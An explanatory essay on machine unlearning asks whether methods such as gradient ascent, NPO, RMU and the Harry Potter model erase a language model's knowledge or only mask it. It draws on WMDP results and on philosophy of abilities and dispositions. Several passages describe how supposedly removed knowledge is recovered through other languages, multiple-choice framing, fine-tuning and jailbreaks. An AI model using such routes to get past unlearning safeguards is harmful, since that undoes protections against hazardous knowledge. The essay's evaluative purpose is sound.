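# Whether capability removal erases a language model's skill or only masks it

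## What capability removal is and how it is usually tested

Capability removal is the attempt to take a skill or a body of knowledge out of a trained language model. Large models learn from so much internet text that they pick up things their developers don't want them to, such as private addresses, passages from copyrighted novels, and facts that would help someone build a weapon. Researchers mostly call the procedure unlearning. They try to make the model behave as if it had never learned certain data, knowledge or skills, and they usually count the change a success when the model fails a test it used to pass. The model can fail because of erasure, which means that whatever supported the capability is gone, or because of masking, which means that the support is still there but something keeps the model from using it.

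### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the numbers it receives and passes the results to the next. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The weights are the numbers in this arithmetic that stay the same whatever the input text. The model has billions of weights. The "7B" in Zephyr-7B, a freely available model, stands for seven billion. The activations are the intermediate results, which differ from one text to the next.

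Training sets a model's weights through gradient descent. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text and computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gave little probability to the token that came next. It then calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and makes those changes. The gradient is the full set of directions for these changes. After enough repetitions, the model can answer chemistry questions or write code, although nobody programmed either skill into it. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on far less data. Companies use it to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant. Most unlearning methods are also fine-tuning, but are meant to remove a capability.

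A model's knowledge of a virus depends on how many weights act together, and those weights also serve other purposes, so there is no separate file to delete.

### From deleting records to removing knowledge

The problem began as ordinary data deletion. Cao and Yang named it in their 2015 paper, *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They had in mind people who want their private records out of a system, operators whose malware detector has learned from samples planted by an attacker, and users who get poor recommendations because of a wrong entry. A member of their laboratory had lent his laptop to a friend who searched for a television quiz show, and he kept getting news about the show after he deleted the search, because the system had already learned from it.

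They rewrote the learning algorithm so that it uses only a small number of sums computed from the data. To forget a record, the operator subtracts its contribution from each sum and recomputes the model. For one malware detector, retraining without a polluted sample took over a day, while the subtraction took less than a second.

Cao and Yang wanted a system to run, after unlearning, as if the removed data had never existed. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted data (the forget set) trivially meets that standard, and methods that provably give the same result count as exact unlearning. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) contains the best-known scheme, SISA, which splits the training data into shards, trains a model independently on each, and pools their answers. A deletion request then requires retraining only one shard's model. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, sees SISA's main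 appeal as the algorithm itself being the proof, because the other models were never trained on the deleted data.

Large language models put this out of reach. Retraining, even in part, is prohibitively expensive at billions or trillions of weights, as Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, observe, and sharding is no help once someone has trained the model in one piece. What remains is approximate unlearning. The developer takes the finished model and adjusts it until it behaves roughly like a retrained one. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, write the task as

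$$p_u = \arg\min_{p} D(p, p^*)$$

where $p^*$ is the output distribution of a model retrained without the forget set, $D$ is some measure of distance, and $p_u$ is the closest distribution that the method can reach. The formula compares outputs only. A model that masked its knowledge perfectly, on every possible input, would satisfy it as well as a model that had none.

Unlearning was later applied to dangerous capabilities, where the target is harder to identify than a photograph or a customer record. Liu gives the example of "Biden is the US president", a fact that in 2024 appeared in countless wordings across news articles, books and private messages. Even if a developer exactly unlearned every example on a list, the training data would still contain the same information in other forms. Liu therefore expects that removing knowledge learned in the first, large training run will have to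 do without formal guarantees, and he adds that this kind of unlearning can itself be unlearned. There is also usually no model to compare the result with, since hardly anyone has a version of the same large model that never saw the material.

### Gradient ascent and NPO

The simplest approximate method runs training backwards. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, applied it to passages that a model had memorised. Training normally makes a passage more probable, and gradient ascent makes it less so by minimising

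$$\mathcal{L}_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $F$ is the forget set, $x$ is a prompt, and $y$ is the continuation the model should forget. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$ given $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set. Jang and colleagues reported that larger models forgot the passages with little or no damage to their other performance.

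The damage shows when the method runs for longer or has more to forget. A logarithm has no floor, so the loss can go on falling for ever, and training keeps pushing at full strength against a passage that the model stopped producing long ago. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse: general performance drops quickly to zero and the model writes gibberish. Their own method, NPO, adds a brake:

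$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before unlearning, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $r$ is the passage's probability under the current model divided by its probability under $\pi_0$. Differentiating the formula gives the gradient ascent update multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. Both $r$ and the multiplier start at 1. With $\beta = 1$, once a passage has become a hundred times less probable, the multiplier is about 0.02, so training has little further effect on that passage. Zhang and colleagues tried both methods on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth of the training data, while NPO gave reasonable results when forgetting half or more.

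Both formulas act on the probability of particular outputs, and neither has a term for what inside the model produces them. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that gradient ascent undoes what gradient descent did in training. It proves for simple linear models that if two of them learn from the same data in different orders and then undergo gradient ascent on the same forget set, the gap between their behaviours grows exponentially with the number of steps. After a certain point, at least one of them must be far from the retrained model that both should match. Language models are not linear, so the proof does not automatically apply to them.

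### The standard test

The usual test for dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues released with an unlearning method in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. An early version had 4,157 questions, and the conference version has 3,668. To avoid publishing dangerous instructions, Li and colleagues asked about knowledge that is closely related to the dangerous kind, leads up to it, or is one component of it. To check this substitution, they also tested their models on 122 biosecurity questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. The models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

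The tester gives the model a question with four options, labelled A to D, and the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. Random guessing is right 25% of the time, so unlearning should bring WMDP accuracy down to 25% while leaving accuracy on MMLU, a general exam covering dozens of academic subjects, unchanged. A lower WMDP score, such as 5%, is no improvement, because the model would have to identify the right answers to avoid them so often.

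Suppose a model gets 640 of 1,000 four-choice questions on hazardous topics right and scores 60% on a general exam. After unlearning, it gets 270 right and scores 59%. If a model can answer a share $k$ of the questions and picks at random on the others, its expected accuracy is $k + (1-k)/4$. By that formula, the model could answer 52% of the hazardous questions before unlearning and under 3% after. Picking at random on every question would give 250 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. Most papers would report that the unlearning succeeded, because 270 is close to chance and the general score barely fell.

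Real results are less clean. Li and colleagues applied RMU, their method for scrambling a model's internal activations on hazardous text, to Zephyr-7B.

| Zephyr-7B, accuracy in % | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biosecurity | 63.7 | 31.2 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 |
| MMLU | 58.1 | 57.1 |

They describe the WMDP scores as near random, which is accurate for cybersecurity but slightly overstates the drop for biosecurity. On a test of 1,000 questions, 312 right answers would be more than four standard deviations above the number expected from guessing. The model may have kept some knowledge, or it may just be able to rule out options that look implausible. Although the average MMLU score stayed steady, scores fell steeply in virology and computer security, the two subjects closest to what the method was meant to remove.

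### Four readings of a low score

The invented model's developers hope the knowledge is gone, and its score of 270 right answers is consistent with that.

The knowledge may also still be in the model but blocked. Liu describes a form of unlearning that involves no training, in which the developer instructs a capable chat model to pretend that it does not know who Harry Potter is. This works best for famous subjects, because the model needs detailed knowledge of a subject to feign ignorance of it convincingly. The weights don't change, so nothing is erased. Fine-tuning might have a similar effect that is harder to detect, by leaving the knowledge in place but preventing the model from using it to answer.

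A model may also score low because it refuses to answer. Ren and colleagues list a family of methods that train a model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. If the tester grades written replies, every refusal counts as an error. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters partly avoids this problem, since one letter always ranks highest, but training a model to refuse may well change the ranking too. Li and colleagues wrote that an unlearned model might keep hazardous knowledge and refuse to answer, so they also examined the model's activations.

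A low score may only mean that the model can no longer handle multiple-choice questions. A model that always picks A scores 25% if the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, however much virology it knows. The MMLU score is a partial safeguard, since MMLU uses the same format and a model that couldn't handle it at all would fail there too. But MMLU can't detect a model that mishandles the format only when the subject is hazardous. Letter scores can also make a model look more capable than it is. LLMU, one of the rival methods that Li and colleagues tried, cut Zephyr-7B's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 7.33 to 1.00. This left the model barely able to hold a conversation, yet it still picked the right letter on 59.5% of the biosecurity questions, nearly as many as before.

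Researchers disagree about what such scores mean, even for a single method. Li and colleagues took their results to suggest that RMU does more than mask the information. Ren and colleagues sort methods by whether they aim at removal or suppression. They put RMU under suppression, and gradient ascent and NPO under removal, but add that many methods in the removal group may work like suppression in practice.

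### Facts, skills and tendencies

Developers may also want to remove different kinds of things, including facts, skills and tendencies. A fact is a single piece of information, such as the name of a compound. A skill is the ability to do something, such as finding the flaw in a program. It does not reduce to a list of facts, since a programmer who forgot any ten of the things she knows could still program. Facts and skills are both capabilities, whereas a tendency is what a model does when nobody steers it, such as flattering the user or refusing certain requests. Training a model to refuse changes a tendency and may leave the capability as it was, which is why a cleverly worded prompt (a jailbreak) can often still get the answer.

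WMDP mostly tests facts. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker much, but they acknowledge that a model with a high score may still be unable to put the knowledge together in the right steps. A drop in WMDP score is therefore weak evidence about a model's skills, and even weaker evidence about its tendencies, which a quiz does not measure.

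### Public weights and company interfaces

How much the difference between erasure and masking matters depends on who holds the weights. Li and colleagues were mainly thinking of models run by a company, where users send text through an interface and get back only text and perhaps some probabilities. The company can filter inputs and outputs, close accounts, or quickly replace the model. Masking a capability well may be safe enough in that setting. Ren and colleagues take roughly this view when they write that filtering harmful knowledge may require only suppressing it at the output, though data-protection law may require real removal.

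Masking a skill is hard to accept as a safeguard when a model's weights are public. Anyone with a copy can read its activations, change its weights and fine-tune it on any data without the developer seeing. The developer also cannot recall the copies. If the knowledge is still in the model, someone with a copy may be able to recover the skill without supplying that knowledge themselves.

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through the interface, which gives them part of this power without the weights. Li and colleagues propose that the provider run unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and before the model goes into service. They also propose that the provider keep an unrestricted version for approved users, such as virologists and security researchers. Both measures require the provider to still control the model.

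## The pianist without arms and the packed glass: lost abilities and blocked ones

Philosophers were debating whether someone who has stopped doing a thing can still do it long before machine unlearning existed. They have considered people who lose limbs or nerve, and objects such as a glass that doesn't break because somebody packed it well. Most would agree that failing to perform doesn't by itself show that an ability is gone. They disagree about what else must be true for the ability to be gone, and a developer needs to answer the same question about a model that has begun to fail its tests.

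### A pianist who still knows how

A master pianist loses both arms in an accident. She can no longer play, but it seems natural to say she still knows how. The philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson used this case in 2001 as a counterexample to Gilbert Ryle's claim, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), that knowing how to do something is an ability.

Ryle took know-how to be a disposition, a standing readiness like the brittleness of glass, but one that shows in far more ways. A good pianist plays the piece in front of her, but she also recovers from a slip and copes with a stiff keyboard. He rejected the idea that people act intelligently by first considering a truth and then applying it. People can consider a truth intelligently or stupidly, and if doing it intelligently meant considering a further truth first, they would never finish considering and start to act.

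Stanley and Williamson answered that know-how is knowledge of a truth. On their view, a pianist knows how to play if she knows, of some way of playing, that it is a way for her to play. A person can still know a truth after an accident has taken away every means of acting on it.

Snowdon (2003), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, presented five more cases against Ryle's equation. In one, a great chef loses his arms and can't make an omelette, yet he is still the man to consult if you want to learn. In another, a man visiting New Zealand explains over the telephone how to open his safe in England, although he couldn't reach it for at least thirty-six hours and his hands are shaking from drink. In a third, a woman at the top of a burning building sees that the only way out is along a narrow ledge, but she is too afraid to get onto it. Each of them can tell others something about how to do the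 task, and Snowdon argues that this makes it very hard to deny that they know how.

Noë replies in *Against intellectualism* (2005) that the pianist hasn't lost her ability. Someone may be unable to play because she lacks the skill, or because she has it but lacks something she needs to use it. Nobody thinks a pianist loses her skill when she loses her piano, and Noë believes we think of her arms in the same way. If so, she has both the know-how and the ability, and her case doesn't refute Ryle's equation of the two.

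Noë adds that soon after the accident the pianist seems only to lack arms, but as the years pass she increasingly seems to lack the ability itself. He links this to changes in her brain. The areas that used to serve her hands no longer receive signals from them and begin to reorganise, which may destroy the basis of her skill. She is still a fine teacher and judge of playing, but in his view this doesn't show that she has kept the ability, because knowing how a thing is done is different from knowing how to do it.

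The same distinction raises doubts about the example of Snowdon's chef, who may by now know only how one makes an omelette. It hardly affects the example of the man with the safe, since opening a safe takes little more than knowing the combination. The argument that know-how outlives ability is therefore strongest where the know-how is mostly knowledge of facts, and weakest where it consists of trained movement. The usual story also describes no change to the pianist's brain, so people who readily say that she still knows how to play are probably imagining that everything her training built up is still there. They have no reason to think otherwise until Noë mentions the reorganisation.

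Snowdon also points out that "can" has more than one sense. A brilliant violinist with a broken arm can't play the Brahms concerto in one sense, because of the arm, but in another sense he can, because he knows the piece well and the arm will heal. Anyone arguing about whether know-how and ability are separable has to specify which sense they mean.

### What would happen if she tried

The best-known account of ability is the conditional analysis. In its simplest form, it holds that a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. In the eighteenth century, David Hume described liberty similarly, as belonging to everyone who isn't "a prisoner and in chains". Harding and Sharadin have more recently adapted the analysis to language models.

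The analysis matches ordinary judgement about most actions. For example, you would raise your arm if you tried, but you wouldn't lift a bus. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) contains counterexamples in which the analysis attributes an ability that someone lacks, and others in which it rules out an ability that someone has.

Keith Lehrer gave the most famous counterexample in 1968. He imagines being offered a bowl of small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and cannot touch one. Nothing is wrong with his hand, and if he had chosen to take a sweet, he would have taken it. The conditional is true, but he still can't take one because the aversion prevents him from choosing to.

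Donald Davidson tried to avoid this by replacing the attempt with the reasons for it. He proposed that a person can do something intentionally if she would do it given desires and beliefs that made it reasonable. The man with the aversion would eat the sweet if he wanted it, but he is incapable of wanting it, so the same problem arises for wanting instead of trying. Mandelkern and colleagues proposed in 2017 that S can do A if there is some practically available action such that S would do A by trying to do that action. Reaching into the bowl is presumably not available to the man with the aversion, but they don't explain availability in other terms, and it looks very much like ability.

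A good golfer who misses an easy putt is a counterexample in the other direction. She tried and missed, so it is false that she would have holed the putt if she had tried, but we still think she can hole putts like that one. Anthony Kenny's hopeless darts player is the reverse case. He hits the bull once in his life and can't repeat it, and we don't credit him with the ability to hit it.

Because single attempts are poor evidence, Romy Jaster's 2020 account uses a proportion. Simplified, a person has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough share of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do the thing. This works well for the golfer and the darts player, but the result depends heavily on which situations are relevant. For example, the violinist with the broken arm will do badly in all the situations he meets this month but very well in those he meets next year.

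### General and specific ability

Philosophers usually explain the violinist's case by distinguishing general from specific ability, a distinction that Tony Honoré drew in 1964 and Alfred Mele in 2003. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racket still has the general ability to serve, which she owes to her training. She also has the specific ability when she stands at the service line with a racket and a ball, because nothing then prevents her from serving.

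A defender of the conditional analysis can use the distinction between general and specific ability to explain the missed putt. The conditional describes specific ability, which the golfer lacked at that moment, but she kept her general ability. The distinction doesn't help with the red sweets, where the conditional is true but the specific ability is missing.

Philosophers disagree about whether general or specific ability is more basic. On one view, general ability is basic, and a person has a specific ability when she has the general one and an opportunity to use it. John Maier suggested in 2015 that specific ability may be basic instead, so that having a general ability is just having the specific ability across a certain range of circumstances. The two views differ about someone who has failed in every circumstance anyone has observed. If general ability is basic, she might have it and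 never show it. On Maier's suggestion, she has it only if there are circumstances in the right range in which she really would be in a position to do the thing.

The range can also be wide or narrow. In 2015, Simon Kittle called abilities with a wide range global and those with a narrow range local. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a tennis player who can serve only in still air, on a good court and with no distractions. Her ability is general because she keeps it even when she is at home in bed, but she can use it in few conditions. A tester who tried her on windy days would report that she couldn't serve.

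Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes narrow abilities from wide ones. A person's narrow abilities depend only on their internal constitution, so two people who are exactly alike inside have the same narrow abilities, given the same laws of nature. Wide abilities also depend on the person's surroundings. By this distinction, a pianist without a piano keeps the narrow ability to play, but a pianist without arms loses it. Noë's comparison between the arms and the piano works only if the pianist's arms count as equipment.

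### A packed glass, an antidote and a wire

Glasses are simpler test cases than people because they don't try to do things or develop aversions. Several well-known cases refute the simple analysis of fragility, on which a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it.

In 1992, Mark Johnston described a fragile glass stuffed with packing that supports its walls, so it would not break if struck. The glass is still fragile because the packing has not changed the glass itself, which would break if someone removed the packing and struck it. Johnston called this masking. People who suspect that unlearning only masks a skill use the word in much the same way.

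The antidotes Alexander Bird described in 1998 act at a later stage, breaking the causal chain after the stimulus arrives but before the response follows. If someone swallows poison, then takes an antidote and survives, what she swallowed was still poison. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* gives the example of a device that absorbs the shock waves in a glass after it is struck.

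In C. B. Martin's example, testing a wire changes whether it is live. Ordinarily, a wire is live if current would flow from it into any conductor that touched it. Martin imagined a machine, the electro-fink, that senses when a conductor touches the wire. On one setting, the machine makes a dead wire live on contact, so current would flow into the conductor even though the untouched wire is dead. On the reverse setting, the machine cuts off a live wire on contact, so current would not flow even though the untouched wire is live. Philosophers call a disposition finkish if it would vanish when tested, and they call the lack of a disposition finkish if the test would produce the disposition.

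Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, answers the objection that the electro-fink can't work. The objection is that if the machine takes any time to act, some current flows first, and if it takes no time, it requires instantaneous causation, which real machines don't have. Lewis redefines the response as delivering enough current for long enough to electrocute someone. An ordinary fast circuit-breaker then does everything that the electro-fink did on its reverse setting.

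Packing and finks cause different mistakes in testing. A tester who strikes the packed glass and sees it survive may think it is sturdy, although it is as fragile as before. With the dead wire, the touch itself makes the wire live, so a tester who gets a shock may think it was live all along. Anyone who retrains a model to check whether it still has a skill risks the second mistake, because the retraining may have taught the model that skill.

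### Lewis's causal basis

Martin concluded that dispositions can't be analysed in terms of anything simpler. Lewis thought a better conditional could analyse them, and he built it around what he called a causal basis. When a fragile glass breaks, the causes include the blow and some property of the glass, presumably to do with how its parts hold together. That property is the causal basis of the glass's fragility. Different fragile things may have different causal bases. Glass-blowers make a new joint less fragile by annealing it, which alters the basis, whereas packing a glass in a box leaves the basis unchanged.

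In Lewis's final version, a thing is disposed at a certain time to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if it has some property B that meets these conditions:

- B is intrinsic, which means that it belongs to the thing itself and not to its surroundings.
- The thing already has B at that time.
- If the stimulus came and the thing kept B for long enough, the stimulus and B together would cause the response.
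- B is everything that the thing itself contributes to that cause.

The third condition deals with finks. Lewis imagines a sorcerer who is fond of one fragile glass and watches over it. If anyone strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that makes it too tough to break. Under the analysis, the glass is still fragile, like every other glass from the same production line, because it would break if someone struck it and it kept B in spite of the sorcerer.

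The sorcerer's glass also shows why the basis has to be intrinsic. It is an exact duplicate of the other glasses, so it would be odd if a man standing next to it changed how fragile it is. Lewis's everyday example is Willie, a weakling and a pacifist whose very large brother is strong and willing to fight. Messing with Willie is dangerous because of his brother's disposition rather than his own.

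The last condition excludes things that have only part of what they need. Suppose that breaking requires two properties, and the glass has one and would gain the other when struck. The glass would then break, and the property it has now would be among the causes. But Lewis denies that the glass is fragile now, because it has only part of the basis.

He also describes a glass that is fragile because of one property. If struck, it would lose that property, at once acquire a different one that also makes it fragile, and break. The breaking wouldn't manifest the fragility the glass had before the blow. So a thing can have a disposition before a test and behave accordingly during it, without the behaviour coming from what was there before. Martin and Max Deutscher had earlier set a comparable causal requirement for memory.

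When we ask whether a glass would break, Lewis requires only the basis of its fragility to stay the same. He rejects the seemingly simpler approach of holding everything about the glass fixed, because a glass whose internal state stayed exactly the same under a blow would not bend, compress or vibrate, and so couldn't break.

Lewis designed his analysis to handle finks, and masks give it more trouble. The packed glass keeps its basis throughout, so supposing that it keeps the basis adds nothing, and it still wouldn't break. Read strictly, his analysis implies that a packed glass isn't disposed to break if struck, which is the answer Johnston's case was meant to discredit. Lewis responds by describing the stimulus more carefully. For example, a poison is disposed to kill those who take it without its antidote. He suspects that his disagreement with people who prefer to speak of masking may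 be only about book-keeping.

That works when we know the antidote. For most dispositions, nobody could list in advance everything that might get in the way, and a definition that ended "unless something prevents it" would be close to a tautology. But this problem concerns when to apply the word "fragile", and it doesn't affect Lewis's distinction between a glass that keeps the property that would help to break it and a glass that has lost that property.

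### Whether abilities can be masked

Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara have proposed that abilities are dispositions too, or something very close. On Fara's version (2008), a person is able to do something in certain circumstances if she is disposed to do it when she tries in those circumstances. A packed glass is still fragile, and by the same reasoning a person who is prevented from acting still has the ability to act.

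These philosophers want to defend free will. As Vetter explains in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, they aim to show that people could have acted otherwise even if the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. They often discuss a case from Harry Frankfurt, in which someone chooses to do something and does it, while an onlooker stands ready to alter her brain if she is about to choose differently, but never has to. Most people feel that she couldn't have done otherwise. If abilities are like fragility, she could have, because the onlooker only stands ready to intervene, and the glass stays fragile while the sorcerer does the same.

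Randolph Clarke objected in 2009 that this leaves out what people care about when they ask what someone is able to do. Suppose something would stop me if I tried to act, and I control neither its presence nor its effect. My competence may be unimpaired, but whether I use it isn't up to me, and in an ordinary sense I am unable to act. The defenders can reply that Clarke means specific ability and they mean general ability. That reply probably resolves the contradiction, but it requires them to concede that "able" has two senses. A concert promoter deciding whether to sell tickets for tonight should use Clarke's sense, while a teacher deciding whether the pianist must start again with scales should use Fara's.

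Other objections are harder to treat as disagreements about words. Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that the new theories share some of the old analysis's problems. The man with the aversion to red sweets appears to be disposed to take one if he tries, but he is still unable to take one. Fara believes his account can deal with such cases, but Clarke doubts it.

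Some masks are outside the thing they affect, as packing is outside the glass and the onlooker is outside the person, but a phobia is inside. Clarke and Kittle hold that something intrinsic to a thing can mask one of its dispositions, and Sungho Choi denies it. His denial is understandable, because if the obstacle is part of the thing, it is less clear that the thing has a blocked ability rather than no ability. Lewis accepts both descriptions in the case of finks. If a glass had one internal property that would cause it to break, and another that would remove the first as soon as anyone struck it, he would be content to call the glass both disposed to break and disposed not to. The dispute matters for unlearning because a block that fine-tuning has put into a model lies in the weights, along with everything else the model has learned.

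### Having learned, and being able to learn

Aristotle drew a distinction in *De Anima* II.5 that applies to all of these cases. He wrote that we may call someone a knower because she is human and humans can acquire knowledge. We may also call her one because she has learned grammar and can use it when she wishes, if nothing external prevents her. She is a knower in the fullest sense while she is recognising a particular letter as an A. A newborn and a sleeping grammarian both know grammar only potentially, because neither is using it. But the newborn has to be changed by teaching before she can use it, while the grammarian only has to wake up and start using it.

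Most people imagine the armless pianist as someone who finished learning long ago but is now prevented from playing, which makes her more like the grammarian in Aristotle's scheme than the newborn. If her brain gradually loses what practice gave it, she moves back towards the newborn's condition. The scheme has no separate place for someone in between, who would need lessons again but far fewer than a beginner.

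Barbara Vetter's theory of potentiality, from her books and papers of the 2010s, allows for more stages. A potentiality, in her sense, is a thing's potential to do or be something, without any particular stimulus attached. A glass has the potentiality to break, and a tennis player has the potentiality to play tennis. Potentialities can also be iterated, meaning that a thing can have the potentiality to acquire a potentiality. Someone who has never held a violin can't play it, but unlike her desk, she can acquire the ability, so she has an iterated potentiality to play. An infant has one too, with more stages to go through first.

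A pianist who had lost her skill completely but could learn again would still have an iterated potentiality to play, which is the potential to acquire the ability. Nearly everyone in her audience would have one too. The fact that she could come to play again is therefore very little evidence that she has kept any of her skill.

### One pianist and several verdicts

Suppose a pianist who has both her arms and has given concerts for twenty years sits down one day and can't play. She tries every morning for a month and produces only wrong notes. One doctor thinks a small stroke has destroyed what her practice built up. Another thinks she has lost nothing and that a surge of fear disrupts her playing each time she begins. None of the philosophers discussed this case, but their accounts have fairly clear implications for it.

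| Account | If fear is the cause | If a stroke is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional analysis | Can't play | Can't play |
| General and specific ability | Has only the general ability | Has neither |
| Stanley and Williamson | Knows how | Knows how, if she still knows of a way for her to play |
| Noë | Knows how, but can't use the skill | Doesn't know how |
| Lewis | Disposed to play on trying without fear | Not disposed to play |
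| Fara | Able to play | Not able to play |
| Clarke | Competent, but unable to play | Neither competent nor able |
| Aristotle | Has learned | Can learn |
| Vetter | Has the potentiality to play | Has only an iterated potentiality |

A few of these entries go beyond what the philosophers wrote. Aristotle mentioned external obstacles, and fear isn't one. Choi would question whether an internal fear can mask an ability. The entry for the conditional analysis is the most secure. It is the same for both diagnoses because the analysis's verdict depends only on what happens when she tries. To tell the diagnoses apart, we need to know her condition between attempts.

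Suppose she takes lessons and is playing again after six weeks. Her playing alone doesn't show that she had the ability all along. She may have had it, if the lessons calmed her. But if the stroke did the damage, the lessons have given her a new basis for playing, as the blow gave one to Lewis's swapping glass. It would be better evidence that the old basis survived if she could also play a sonata she knew before her illness and hadn't gone through with anyone since.

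## The Harry Potter model: asking the same thing in other ways

In October 2023, two Microsoft researchers released a language model that appeared to have forgotten the Harry Potter books. In its answers, Harry Potter was a British actor, writer and director, and his best friends were a talking cat and a dragon. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) describe in *Who's Harry Potter?* how they made it by modifying Llama-2-7B. This took about one hour of processor time, compared with the more than 184,000 hours Meta spent training the original. They believed theirs was the first effective unlearning technique for a model that writes text, and they put the model online so that skeptics could question it in ways the researchers hadn't tried. The model is long obsolete, but researchers still check unlearning much as its critics did, by asking for the same knowledge in another form.

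### Predicting what a non-reader would write

Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted text less likely, worked poorly here. Most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. If a character says "my name is Harry", training the model not to predict "Harry" mainly damages its ability to understand "my name is". If the model learns not to name Ron as Harry's best friend, it will name Hermione, another character from the books.

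Eldan and Russinovich wanted to know what a model that had never been trained on the Harry Potter books would have predicted for each token in them. They had no such model, so they estimated its predictions in two ways.

First, they trained Llama further on the books. The resulting "reinforced" model continued "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing else pointed to Harry Potter. Tokens that gained from this extra training were probably specific to the books, so they marked those tokens down:

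$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

Each $v$ is a list of the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, before it turns them into probabilities. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Suppose the original model gives "Ron" a score of 9 and "Tom" 6, while the reinforced model gives them 11 and 5. With $\alpha = 2$, "Ron" falls to 5 and "Tom" stays at 6, so "Tom" becomes the generic prediction. The formula fails when the original model already gives a name from the books a high probability, because further training then hardly raises that name's score.

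For the second estimate, they had GPT-4 list names and expressions peculiar to the books and suggest ordinary substitutes. Hogwarts became Mystic Academy, and Quidditch became Skyball. They rewrote the books using about 1,500 of these substitutions and recorded what the original model predicted at each point in the altered text. They then combined the two estimates and fine-tuned the model to make the generic predictions when reading the original text.

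Before the fine-tuning, the model gave "magic" a 22% chance of following "Harry Potter studies". After 120 steps, that chance was zero to four decimal places, and the chance of "the" had risen from 9% to 57%. Eldan and Russinovich also scored the model's continuations for familiarity with the books, and the score fell almost to zero. The largest loss on any of seven general benchmarks was 2.3 percentage points.

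They claimed to have erased the text from the model's memory "whenever it is prompted with its context". That qualification matters because the fine-tuning had taught the model how to continue passages like those in the books. They had to test whether the fine-tuning had also removed the facts from answers to other kinds of question.

### The books in Russian and in a quiz

One way around the fine-tuning was to ask questions in another language. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports the model's answers to questions in Russian. The model identified Harry Potter as a character connected with J. K. Rowling's novels and Severus Snape as a teacher at a school of magic. Its answer about Dumbledore is weaker evidence because the question already placed him in the Harry Potter series, and the model added only that the author was the English writer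 J. K. Rowling. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) also argued that removing Harry Potter was harder than Eldan and Russinovich had reported.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the model more fully in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. Measured by familiarity, its apparent forgetting held up well under new conditions. But they could still reliably extract more knowledge of the books than their baseline predicted, and the model answered quiz questions about Harry Potter about as well as the original Llama. Its activations also held knowledge of the books in a form comparable to the original's. The fine-tuning had damaged its knowledge of related subjects.

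A model can do badly at continuing a passage and well on a quiz because recognising an answer is easier than producing one. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, measured the difference on 18 subjects, including Harry Potter. They applied RMU, the method that scrambles activations on unwanted text, to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. The altered model answered 7.3% of open questions correctly, but 43.4% of the same questions when given four options. Guessing explains some of the gap, but after correcting for that, the model still seems able to recognise about a quarter of the answers.

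### Two invented authors and forty questions

Real books are hard to use in such tests because their contents appear all over the internet. TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) avoids this problem by using 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. A researcher fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs, then tries to remove what it learned about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Since nobody had written about these people before, it also takes little compute to train a reference model that has learned only the authors the researcher wants to keep.

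Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst described a study using TOFU in a post on Microsoft's research blog, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, on 30 November 2026. The next day, eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reported recovery in up to 84.3% of tests. In Taiwan, 何 (2026), in *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成*, concluded that nearly all the information had leaked. Both articles quoted the study's figures correctly, but the figures don't support 何's conclusion.

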